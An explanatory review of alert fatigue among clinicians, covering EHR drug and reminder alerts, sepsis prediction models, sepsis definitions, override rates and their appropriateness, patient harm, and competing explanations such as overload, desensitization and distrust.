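# Alert fatigue among clinicians who oversee clinical decision support and sepsis prediction models

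## What are clinical alerts, sepsis models and alert fatigue?

Clinical alerts are messages about a particular patient that software shows to a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. They come from the electronic health record (EHR), the software that hospitals and clinics use to keep patient records and order tests and drugs. The EHR functions that give patient-specific warnings, reminders and recommendations are called clinical decision support (CDS). Many of these check simple facts, such as whether a new drug reacts badly with one the patient already takes. Others use statistical models to estimate, many times a day, whether a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection.

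The software warns a clinician, who decides what to do. The warning is useful only if the clinician reads and weighs it, but clinicians get many warnings that turn out not to matter. Alert fatigue is a reduced response that people attribute to receiving too many alerts, or too many uninformative ones.

### One doctor's shift

A doctor on a general medical ward might open a patient's chart to check a potassium result and find the screen covered by a box saying that the patient has no resuscitation plan on file. She closes the box and looks for the result. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) describes hospital alerts of this kind, including reminders about preventing blood clots. Outpatient clinics also use reminders for overdue care. At the New York health centers studied in *Effects of workload, work complexity,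 and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), the EHR checked each patient's age, sex and diagnoses against a schedule. When a yearly flu vaccine or a quarterly diabetes test was due, a reminder usually appeared as the clinician opened the record.

When a doctor orders codeine for a patient whose record lists a morphine allergy, an alert interrupts the order. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes how these alerts work at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital. The software alerts the doctor if the new drug exactly matches the recorded allergen, or if the two share a drug class, as codeine and morphine do, or a broader allergen group. An order for furosemide, a diuretic, can therefore set off an alert for a patient with a recorded allergy to the antibiotic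 Bactrim. The doctor can cancel the order or continue and pick a reason from a list. Drug-interaction alerts work in much the same way, except that the software compares the new drug with the patient's other drugs.

A clinician overrides an alert by dismissing it or continuing with the order it warned against. An override isn't necessarily a mistake. For example, a patient with a recorded codeine "allergy" may have taken the drug a dozen times without trouble, and the record may only reflect a ten-year-old note about nausea. Expert reviewers count an override as appropriate if they read the chart afterward and judge that the clinician had good clinical grounds.

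Both boxes were interruptive alerts, which stopped the doctor's work until she answered or dismissed them. A passive alert, such as a colored flag beside the patient's name, doesn't interrupt her, so she can easily miss it. A hard stop is an interruptive alert with no simple way past it, so she must change the order or get someone else's approval. Each step up makes the warning harder to miss but more harmful when it is wrong. A useless hard stop can delay a drug that the patient needs, while a useless flag does almost no harm.

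In mid-afternoon the doctor gets a third kind of warning, because the sepsis score of the man in bed 12 has crossed the alert threshold. It appears even though she hasn't ordered anything or opened a chart. She can respond to the codeine warning on screen in a few seconds, but for this one she needs to go to the bedside, where she may have to examine him, draw blood and decide about antibiotics.

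### Rules and models

The first two alerts followed rules. A rule is a condition someone wrote down, such as "if the patient has a recorded allergy to drug A and the clinician orders a drug in A's class, show an alert." Anyone can read the rule, see why the alert fired and argue that the drug class is too broad.

Developers build a sepsis prediction model from the records of many thousands of past hospital stays, some with sepsis and most without. An algorithm uses these records to work out how much weight each piece of information should carry, and the model then scores new patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts. Its inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medications. During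 a trial run that kept the scores hidden from clinicians, the model gave every adult in the hospital a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A score of 60 does not mean that the patient has a 60% chance of sepsis.

A sepsis model produces a score, and the hospital chooses the threshold above which that score triggers an alert. A hospital with too many sepsis alerts can raise the threshold, though it will then miss more cases, or it can retrain the model or buy another. Allergy alerts come from a rule, so a hospital that finds them too frequent can rewrite the rule.

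Mass General Brigham used version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, the sepsis score that the company Epic supplies with its EHR. Version 1, from 2018, uses the same weights everywhere. Version 2 followed in 2022, and each hospital system trains it on its own patients. According to Dutta and colleagues, Epic reported that 125 health care organizations were running version 1 and 78 were running version 2 as of May 2025. They think the Epic Sepsis Model may be the most widely used machine learning model in health care. Outside researchers have harshly criticized version 1.

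Alerts spread across the United States along with EHRs, and the federal government paid for much of this expansion. Its Meaningful Use program rewarded hospitals and practices for adopting EHRs and using them in specified ways. Masud and colleagues put the stimulus money at tens of billions of dollars and complain that hospitals adopted commercial systems before anyone had fixed the systems' known limitations. Ancker and colleagues trace the routine pairing of electronic prescribing with drug alerts to this program and to earlier evidence that alerts at the moment of ordering can reduce medication errors. Some reminders existed to meet the program's own requirements, such as one at the New York health centers that prompted clinicians to record a patient's asthma subtype for a quality metric.

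### Sepsis, and when it starts

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction that occurs when the body's response to an infection, such as one in the lungs or urinary tract, injures the patient's own tissues. The kidneys, lungs or circulation begin to fail. According to the CDC's *Sepsis Program Activities in Acute Care Hospitals*, sepsis contributes to at least 1.7 million adult hospitalizations and 350,000 deaths a year in the United States.

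Doctors treat sepsis as an emergency. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend antibiotics ideally within one hour of recognition when a patient is in shock or probably has sepsis. If sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, the guidelines allow up to three hours, with a rapid investigation first. They rate the certainty of the evidence for both time limits as very low. Researchers can hardly assign septic patients at random to wait for treatment, so most of the evidence on timing is observational, as *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis* points out. Those studies favor prompt treatment, which is why a model that detects sepsis before the doctor does is appealing.

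No test confirms sepsis. Clinicians infer it from signs such as fever, a fast pulse or confusion, all of which have other causes. Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016) warn in *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable* that this judgment can be subjective. The infection itself is often unproven, since laboratories grow an organism in only 30% to 40% of cases, according to Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016) in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*.

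A model nevertheless needs a yes-or-no answer for each past patient, and three definitions compete to supply it.

Researchers and model developers mostly use the Sepsis-3 definition. It requires suspected infection plus a rise of at least two points on SOFA, a score that grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 each. In practice, researchers infer suspected infection from a blood culture and a course of antibiotics close together in time.

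SEP-1 is a quality measure from Medicare, the US federal insurance program for older people. It measures the share of patients with severe sepsis or septic shock who received every required step on time. CMS's *Quality Measures Fact Sheet* (2020) lists those steps, which include measuring lactate (a blood marker of strained circulation), drawing blood cultures and giving antibiotics within three hours. Quality Reporting Center's *Hospital VBP Program* (2024) includes SEP-1 among the measures Medicare uses to adjust hospital payments for performance.

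The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed the third definition, the Adult Sepsis Event, to count cases after the fact. A case meets the definition if the EHR shows blood cultures and new antibiotics close in time to signs of organ failure, such as an abnormal laboratory result or the start of mechanical ventilation. The CDC now also uses the definition in a measure that compares hospitals' death rates, described in its *Adult Community-Onset (CO) Sepsis Standardized Mortality Ratio (SMR)*.

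Even a single definition of sepsis can leave the time of onset open to interpretation. Suppose a clinician suspects infection in a patient, and draws cultures and starts antibiotics at 2 p.m. At 6 p.m. his blood results show failing kidneys, enough to add two points to his SOFA score. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, found that researchers using Sepsis-3 variously put the onset at the organ failure, at the suspicion of infection, or at whichever came first. If a model flagged this patient at 4 p.m., it was two hours early by the first interpretation and two hours late by the other two. According to *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, SEP-1 counts time from when the patient meets the last of its criteria. Here that would be 6 p.m. at the earliest.

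Two older bedside scores are also common in this literature, and both can be worked out by hand. SIRS, which dates from 1991, requires two of four signs: abnormal temperature, a heart rate above 90, fast breathing, or an abnormal white blood cell count. The quick SOFA, or qSOFA, requires two of three: a breathing rate of at least 22 a minute, altered mental state, or systolic blood pressure of 100 or less. Singer and colleagues introduced qSOFA and rejected SIRS as a way of identifying sepsis because many hospital patients who never have an infection meet the SIRS criteria. The 2026 guidelines nonetheless prefer SIRS for screening because, according to NEJM Clinician, qSOFA misses more cases. These positions are compatible because false alarms are more acceptable in screening than in a definition, though someone still has to respond to them.

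### Counting hits and false alarms

How many false alarms, and how many misses? Imagine a ward of 100 patients. Ten of them develop sepsis, and a model flags 25.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 72 | 75 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags, 7 of 10, or 70%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag, 72 of 90, or 80%. The doctor sees only the 25 flags, so she wants to know how many of those patients have sepsis. That share is the positive predictive value (PPV), 7 of 25, or 28%. Its reciprocal, 25 divided by 7, is the number needed to evaluate, which means she checks between three and four flagged patients for each true case.

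If the hospital lowers the threshold, the model might flag 45 patients and catch 9 of the 10. Sensitivity rises to 90%, but specificity falls to 60% and PPV to 20%, and the doctor now checks five patients per true case.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a model's performance across all possible thresholds. Matching each of the 10 patients with sepsis to each of the 90 without gives 900 pairs. If the patient with sepsis has the higher score in 720 of them, the AUROC is 720/900, or 0.80. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would reach 1.0.

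A good AUROC can hide a poor PPV, because PPV depends on how common sepsis is and AUROC doesn't. Keep the original threshold, with its sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 80%, and move the model to a hospital where only 2% of patients develop sepsis:

PPV = (0.70 × 0.02) / (0.70 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.98) ≈ 0.067

Now about one flag in 15 is correct, because there are far more people without sepsis for the model to flag by mistake. The model is no worse at distinguishing patients who have sepsis from those who don't.

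The same model can also get quite different results depending on whether it is evaluated per hospital stay or per score. A model that runs every 15 minutes produces 96 scores per patient per day. An encounter-level evaluation counts each hospital stay once, often using the highest score from that stay. A prediction-level evaluation counts every score separately, for example by checking whether sepsis followed within the next 8 or 24 hours. An AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method was used.

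### What "alert fatigue" refers to

Alert fatigue is related to an older problem, alarm fatigue, which concerns the sounds of bedside monitors and other devices. In *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) define alarm fatigue as sensory overload, emotional strain and a dulled response after repeated exposure to frequent or non-actionable alarms. Both problems involve false alarms, but a heart monitor's alarm signals a patient's current condition to everyone in the room, while an EHR alert appears on one person's screen, often while that person is making a decision.

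Alert burden, a more neutral term, means the number of alerts that a clinician or team receives and the work of handling them. It's hard to tell whether a heavy burden produces fatigue because papers use "alert fatigue" in two senses.

The term "alert fatigue" can refer to a behavior or a feeling. Researchers who study the behavior count how often clinicians override alerts, or measure how fast they click, and interpret a weak response as fatigue. Others treat it as a feeling that clinicians report in interviews and questionnaires. *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients*, for example, defines it as a mental state that arises when alerts take too much time and mental energy. Newton and colleagues object that override counts and response times can't fully capture a state of mind, and Ancker and colleagues call the concept "poorly defined", with more than one proposed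 mechanism.

The objection seems right, because judging fatigue from override logs can produce both false positives and false negatives. A doctor who overrides nearly every allergy alert may not be tired at all, and may be correct each time because the patients have all taken the drug before. Another doctor may read every alert to the end, respond sensibly, and go home worn out.

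## How often do clinicians override alerts, and how often are they right to?

Clinicians override about four in five of the drug-interaction warnings they get. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found a pooled override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate varied far more, and was 3.2% in one study and over 90% in another.

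The rates were much the same twenty years ago. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, found 17 papers and reported that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. The evidence was thin, since only nine of those papers had numbers on overriding. Heleen van der Sijs took up the question after doctors at the Rotterdam hospital where she ran the electronic ordering project told her that they often confirmed orders without reading the warnings, as she recalls in her thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009). The one clear exception to these high rates in the early studies was the serious overdose warning, which doctors at one teaching hospital overrode only 27% of the time.

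*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) is a broader review of 23 studies published from 2000 to early 2019. Overall override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, almost the same as in 2006. In studies where reviewers checked the overrides, they judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate.

Override rates vary between hospitals. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018) reports that prescribers observed on three cardiology wards in England overrode 69% of 199 alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95.2% of the 4.4 million alerts logged over two and a half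 years. Inpatient orders there produced more than three alerts per drug. Almost 80% of all the alerts concerned duplicate drugs, and doctors understandably ignored them. For example, a doctor who wanted to give 9 mg of warfarin had to combine several tablet strengths, and the software could flag these as duplicates of each other.

### Which overrides are justified?

How often clinicians are right to override an alert depends heavily on what the alert is about. The lowest figure in Poly and colleagues' range, 29.4%, comes from a study of kidney warnings alone, and the highest, 100%, comes from outpatient overrides of one kind of allergy warning. The table below gives the lowest and highest figures among the individual studies they list.

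| Type of alert | Override rate | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 91% | 83% to 100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% to 96% | 82% to 98% |
| Drug not on the hospital's or insurer's preferred list | 61% to 85% | 57% to 83% |
| Dose | 82% to 97% | 44% to 89% |
| Drug interaction | 56% to 96% | 0% to 84% |
| Kidney function | 74% to 97% | 12% to 88% |
| Drug risky for older patients | 2% to 87% | 14% to 57% |

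(A few of these differ from the ranges in the review's abstract. There the low end for appropriate allergy overrides is 63.4%, but none of the studies in the review's own table is below 83%. The 63.4% appears in that table as a children's hospital's override rate, so it may have slipped into the wrong range.)

Allergy overrides look the most defensible overall, as the codeine example suggested, but not everywhere. In Alsaidan and colleagues' study, two pharmacists reviewed 307 overrides from the Saudi hospitals and found allergy overrides the least justified. They agreed with 62% of overrides for one type of allergy alert and 43% for another, compared with 79.5% for the whole sample. There were only 37 overrides of each type, but a hospital that switched off its allergy alerts based on the international average could be making a mistake.

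The share of drug-interaction overrides judged appropriate varies widely. The 0% figure comes from a handful of overrides in intensive care for which the prescriber had picked "inaccurate warning" as the reason, so it is weak evidence about interaction alerts in general. Without it, the figures range from 12% in outpatient care to 84% in intensive care. Some of that gap may be real, because intensive care staff watch patients closely enough to give drug combinations that would be too dangerous for someone going home. Some of it probably arises because each research team wrote its own criteria for an appropriate override. Reviewers within a team agreed closely, with kappa scores (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.79 to 0.97, but different teams might not have agreed with each other.

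Kidney alerts show that the same hospital can fall at both ends of the range. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, intensive care prescribers overrode 74% of kidney alerts in 2009 to 2011, and reviewers judged only 27% of those overrides appropriate. In 2016 and 2017, prescribers overrode 97%, and reviewers judged 87.5% of those overrides appropriate. Poly and colleagues list both results. Between the two studies, the hospital replaced its home-grown EHR with a commercial one, losing kidney alerts that its own staff had tuned for years. The alerts got worse, which made the doctors' judgment look better. The new system warned about routine orders for potassium and magnesium, which the old one had not, and these warnings accounted for about half of the kidney overrides in the later study.

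### Who overrides, and for which patients

In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied 102,887 medication alerts over 18 months in the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, enough to compare doctors with one another. The alerts were passive lines of text inside the order form, so doctors had nothing to dismiss. The researchers therefore wrote an algorithm that inferred an override when a doctor completed the order without changing what the alert had flagged. Two clinicians checked a sample by hand and found that the algorithm was right 95% of the time. By this measure, doctors overrode 63.8% of the alerts.

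Senior faculty overrode 55.9% of their alerts, compared with 61.1% for fellows and 64.2% for residents, who are still in training. One might expect the opposite, because senior doctors already know what the alert tells them. Yoo and colleagues conclude that even experienced doctors need the software's help. They may be right, but residents received 90% of the alerts and faculty fewer than 2%, so the faculty may have been writing orders mainly in unusual cases. However, the difference remained after adjustment for the doctor's specialty, the patient's complaint and severity, and the types of alert and drug.

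Doctors also overrode a smaller share of alerts for sicker patients: 57.1% for those in the most urgent of five triage categories and 68.6% for those in the least urgent. The rate was 86.4% for patients who had come in with cuts. Doctors may read warnings more carefully when more is at stake, or the alerts may have been better for the sickest patients, whose drugs and doses are more dangerous. Yoo and colleagues did not review whether the overrides were appropriate, so their data don't show which explanation is right.

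Clinicians seem much more likely to override a drug alert when the patient has taken a similar drug before. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about the family of painkillers that includes ibuprofen, for patients whose genes make them slow to break such drugs down. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts, which is low for this literature. They overrode 60% when the patient's record showed an earlier drug from this family and 4% when it didn't, so nearly all the overrides were for patients who had apparently taken something similar before.

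### The reasons clinicians give

The two most common reasons clinicians gave for overriding alerts across Poly and colleagues' studies were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before". Clinicians also said that the benefit outweighed the risk, that there was no reasonable alternative, or that the alert was clinically irrelevant.

If the reasons clinicians select are accurate, many recorded overrides are not rejections of the alert. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, report that doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The reason was "will monitor as recommended" for 33% of the overrides and "will adjust the dose as recommended" for another 27.1%, so in about 60% of overrides the doctor claimed to be following the advice. *User Actions within a Clinical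 Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 59.6% of the time, and the reason they chose most often was that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, which is sensible before changing someone's medication.

Poly and colleagues point out that nothing in the record confirms that doctors who promised to monitor a patient knew of the danger or did the monitoring. They also describe a doctor who overrode an allergy warning for the antibiotic vancomycin, saying the patient had tolerated it before. The patient developed a rash, and reviewers judged the override inappropriate.

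Clinicians often enter whatever override reason will dismiss the alert. In the Saudi logs, they selected "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides and "physician approved override", which explains nothing, for another 43.3%. They typed a reason of their own fewer than 14,000 times in 4.2 million overrides, and Alsaidan and colleagues found that 68% of those entries were gibberish such as "CCCC". Hospitals that want to learn from override reasons have to work with data like this. The data are also some of the more direct evidence that clinicians respond to alerts mechanically, although they show only that clinicians didn't care to explain their overrides. Those clinicians may still have read the alerts.

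### Do patients come to harm?

Most overrides cause no detectable harm. In the three early studies that measured harm, adverse events followed 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overrides, according to van der Sijs, and hardly any were preventable. These overall rates matter less than whether harm is concentrated among the overrides that reviewers think were wrong.

*Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) examined overrides of high-dose warnings in six intensive care units at the Boston hospital. It included warnings that a dose was at least 5% above the recommended maximum, or high for an especially risky drug. Prescribers overrode 93% of them. Two reviewers judged 1,418 overrides and found 88.8% appropriate, including all 262 for insulin infusions. Other reviewers, who didn't know those verdicts, searched the charts for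 adverse drug events (injuries from the drug) and found 5.0 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones (p < 0.001).

That fourfold difference depends on a single patient. The rates count only overrides after which a patient received the drug, which happened in 20 of the 159 inappropriate overrides. One of those 20 led to a possible adverse event, in which a patient with injured kidneys had a change in mental state while taking too high a dose of an antibiotic. The comparison is therefore 1 in 20 inappropriate overrides against 10 in 791 appropriate ones. Fisher's exact test, which Wong and colleagues say they used, gives a p-value of about 0.24 for those counts, so chance could easily explain the difference.

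The other 139 inappropriate orders never reached a patient. Wong and colleagues suspect that a pharmacist, a nurse or another prescriber caught the mistakes first. If so, how much harm overrides cause depends partly on how well those other checks work.

The same team's broader study, which Poly and colleagues summarize, offers better evidence. It covered allergy, interaction, dose, kidney and geriatric alerts in the same units between July 2016 and April 2017. Two pharmacists judged whether 2,448 overrides were appropriate, and reviewers unaware of their verdicts again looked for adverse events. They found 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were 6.14 times as high when the override was inappropriate (95% confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71). The association was in the same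 direction for all five types of alert.

This study's 56 events also need careful interpretation. The reviewers were sure that the drug was to blame in only four. At least 36 of the events were abnormal heart tracings, a sign of risk that other researchers might not have counted as an injury. One death was possibly caused by the drug. The patient, whose heart tracing was already abnormal on arrival, received a new drug despite an interaction warning, had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The study was observational, so the prescribers who overrode alerts inappropriately may have had sicker or more complicated patients in ways that the adjustment missed.

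The rates also imply that roughly three-quarters of the events followed overrides that the pharmacists had approved, because approved overrides were much more common. Patients can still be harmed after an appropriate override, since sometimes every available drug carries a risk.

None of this shows how much harm alerts prevent when clinicians heed them. A review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, found moderate evidence that electronic ordering with medication alerts reduces errors, but only weak evidence that it prevents injuries. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* found only eight controlled studies of interaction alerts in a search covering 1990 through 2024.

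### Why the override rate can't measure fatigue

An override rate combines at least three different things: alerts that should never have appeared, good alerts that a clinician had sound reasons to set aside, and real dangers that a clinician missed. People worry about the last of these, but it can result from ignorance or a badly worded warning rather than alert fatigue.

Clinicians cannot usefully act on some alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompts doctors to verify a new patient's home medications. It fires if the doctor opens the medication list before the pharmacist has finished working on it, so the doctor is right to dismiss it.

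Chart review of overrides is a limited way to tell whether doctors are paying attention to alerts. Suppose that 90 of every 100 alerts on a ward are useless. A doctor who dismisses all 100 without reading them will have 90% of those overrides rated appropriate, and so will one who reads every alert carefully but wrongly dismisses the ten that matter. To find out, a researcher has to look at responses to those ten alerts and compare them with how the same doctors responded earlier, when they had seen fewer alerts.

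The differences between alert types are more informative. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) argues that if fatigue were driving overrides, rates should be similarly high for every type of alert. In the Boston intensive care units, prescribers overrode 97% of kidney alerts and about 2% of geriatric alerts. This doesn't rule out fatigue with the kidney alerts, but it means those prescribers could still tell one kind of warning from another and were not dismissing them all by reflex.

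Acceptance is also an imperfect measure. A doctor can click "acknowledge" and change nothing, which is why Ray and colleagues classed that as an override in their review. A doctor can also accept a bad alert and cancel a drug the patient needed. Van der Sijs counts that as a medication error, even though it looks like a success in the log.

Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews to find a better measure of alert fatigue. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy, which assumes without evidence that more alerts mean more fatigue. Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other factors that affect how clinicians respond. They describe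 this definition as hypothetical, and it still needs testing.

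## Why do clinicians stop responding to alerts?

A hospital that finds a sustained fall in appropriate responses needs to know the cause before it can choose a remedy. Ray and colleagues list three proposed mechanisms: cognitive overload, desensitization and distrust.

Cognitive overload means that clinicians receive more information than they have time or attention to sort. A doctor who gets six alerts about one patient may miss the one that matters, even though she would have acted on it if it had appeared alone. If overload is the cause, clinicians should respond worst when alerts arrive together, when patients are complicated and when they are rushed, and they should respond better once the rush is over.

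Desensitization means that a clinician gets used to an alert. If this is why clinicians stop responding, they should respond most often in the alert's first weeks and less often afterward, even if the alert is always accurate and they have little else to do.

People respond less to a warning that has usually been false. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this distrust the "cry wolf" effect. Ancker and colleagues connect it to probability matching, a tendency to act on a signal about as often as acting on it is useful. If so, how often an alert has been useful matters more than how long it has been in use, and clinicians can be expected to keep responding to a reliable alert for years. Responding less to unreliable alerts is reasonable but dangerous. If ten of every 100 alerts matter and a doctor acts on ten chosen at random, she will on average catch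 only one of the ten that matter.

The overload and distrust explanations overlap. Ancker and colleagues treat uninformative alerts as a source of overload because dismissing them takes effort. But distrust, unlike overload, could also make a doctor ignore a single alert on a quiet afternoon.

### The New York health centers

Ancker and colleagues tested overload and desensitization as explanations, using records from 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners). Between January 2010 and June 2013, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about one in five, either by clicking "accept" or by opening the suggested set of orders.

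The researchers counted repeated alerts because they couldn't check a million alerts by hand for usefulness, and earlier studies had found repeats less informative. They defined a repeat as the same alert to the same clinician about the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. These are relative falls, so one more reminder per visit would lower a clinician's acceptance rate from 20% to 14%. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference.

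That looks like overload from alerts but not from work. However, annual totals show only which clinicians worked more at these health centers, not how busy they were at a given time, and the researchers had no data on time pressure or interruptions. One result also contradicts the overload explanation. Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, nearly twice as many for each extra drug alert. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many drugs they took, explains this result.

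The study also leaves cause and effect unclear, because it compared clinicians with one another. A clinician who ignores a reminder about an overdue vaccine presumably gets the same reminder at the next visit, because the vaccine is still overdue. Ignoring reminders could therefore cause both the repeats and the higher number of reminders per visit. Clinicians were more likely to override a repeat for the same patient if they had overridden the reminder the first time (87.9% of repeats, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted it).

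The drug alerts were much less informative about fatigue because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left acceptance almost no room to fall (a floor effect). If a clinician gets 4,000 reminders a year and accepts 800, a 30% fall leaves 560, which is easy to detect. If she also gets 1,000 drug alerts and accepts three, the same fall leaves two, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The estimated effect of repeats was at least as large for drug alerts as for reminders, but chance could explain the drug alert result. Nurse practitioners in the study were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, but they still accepted only 0.9% of them, compared with 0.2% for physicians.

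Ancker and colleagues cite two other studies in support of the overload explanation. One reviewed charts after interaction alerts for the blood thinner warfarin and found only one factor associated with inappropriate overrides, the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. This evidence is useful because it concerns mistakes rather than overrides in general.

The other study comes from a children's hospital, where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The pharmacists may have started paying more attention, but the rate could have fallen this much without any change in their behavior. If they overrode 93 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%.

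### Does response fade with time?

To test for desensitization, Ancker and colleagues looked for reminders that were new during the study and had run for at least six months. Only six had enough data. One peaked early and then dropped, but it was a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, and later in the season more of them would have had the vaccine elsewhere. Two rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the other three showed no clear pattern.

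*Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012) followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks and found that they became less responsive to an alert prompting them to refer patients to a clinical trial. The response rate fell by 2.7% with each time period and was still between 30% and 40% at the end. Ancker and colleagues describe this as a fall of 2.7% a week, from about 50% to about 35%, but losing 2.7% every week would have brought 50% down to about 19% over 36 weeks. The periods were probably two or three weeks long.

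Health Data Management's *Study*, a trade-press summary, reports that referrals to the trial fell faster than responses to the alert. The physicians may have become used to the alert, or they may have run out of suitable patients they hadn't already asked.

The largest study of change over time comes from the Seoul hospital where Yoo and colleagues studied the emergency department. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 2.7 million medication alerts to 993 doctors over the 18 months after the hospital launched a new EHR. The alerts were of the same passive kind, and doctors overrode 61.9% of them. The override rate started rising around month 12, and the average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. New staff can't explain the rise, because the analysis included only doctors who had written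 orders in every month.

Cha and colleagues suggest that a year of use may have caused enough fatigue to increase overrides. But in their data, the alerts also became more frequent after the first year, and the override rate rose most among doctors who received many of them. Because time and alert volume changed together, the study can't separate desensitization from overload. The override rate was also stable for the first year, which is odd if desensitization caused the rise, because desensitization should begin as soon as the novelty wears off.

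*Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022) helps to explain these mixed results. The study followed one passive alert at UCLA Health for 41 months, covering 418 physicians and 55,649 office visits. The alert appeared when a patient's questionnaire answers suggested at least mild depression. Physicians could respond by adding a diagnosis, opening further guidance or recording what had been done. For well over a year, they responded 50% to 60% of the time. Then, in June 2019, the average number of other alerts in the same visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2, and responses to the depression alert began a long decline.

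Responses declined over many months, as the number of alerts each physician had recently seen grew. Overload within the visit doesn't fully explain this decline, because it should have lowered responses at once. The number of alerts a physician had recently seen also predicted responses much better than the number of other alerts in the visit did. The table gives response rates adjusted for differences between physicians and patients.

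| Alerts the physician saw in the previous 90 days | Response to the depression alert |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39.3% |
| 125 to 333 | 42.0% |
| 334 to 720 | 31.5% |
| More than 720 | 19.8% |

By comparison, the response rate was 35.2% when no other alert appeared in the visit and 29.7% when three or more did. The results were similar when Murad and colleagues controlled for all fixed differences between physicians, so they don't just reflect less responsive physicians getting more alerts. But the listed adjustments don't include the date, so the apparent effect of alert totals may be due to something else that changed after mid-2019, such as the pandemic.

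Response patterns suggest that physicians were still reading the depression alert and judging whether it added anything. They were more likely to respond when the patient's score was more severe, and less likely when depression was already on the problem list. Psychiatrists responded 7.8% of the time, compared with about 35% for internists and family doctors, presumably because psychiatrists usually know already that a patient may be depressed.

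The New York and UCLA findings conflict less than they seem to. The typical New York clinician received about 1,000 reminders every 90 days, more than the 720 that put a UCLA physician in the most heavily alerted quarter. The New York clinicians may have already become less responsive to alerts in general before the six new reminders appeared, leaving little further decline to observe. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that heavy exposure could have hidden desensitization in this way.

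The alerts also differed in whom they helped. A vaccine reminder is usually about a shot the patient in the room is due for, while a trial recruitment alert mainly helps the researchers. Physicians may have lost patience with the recruitment alert sooner for that reason.

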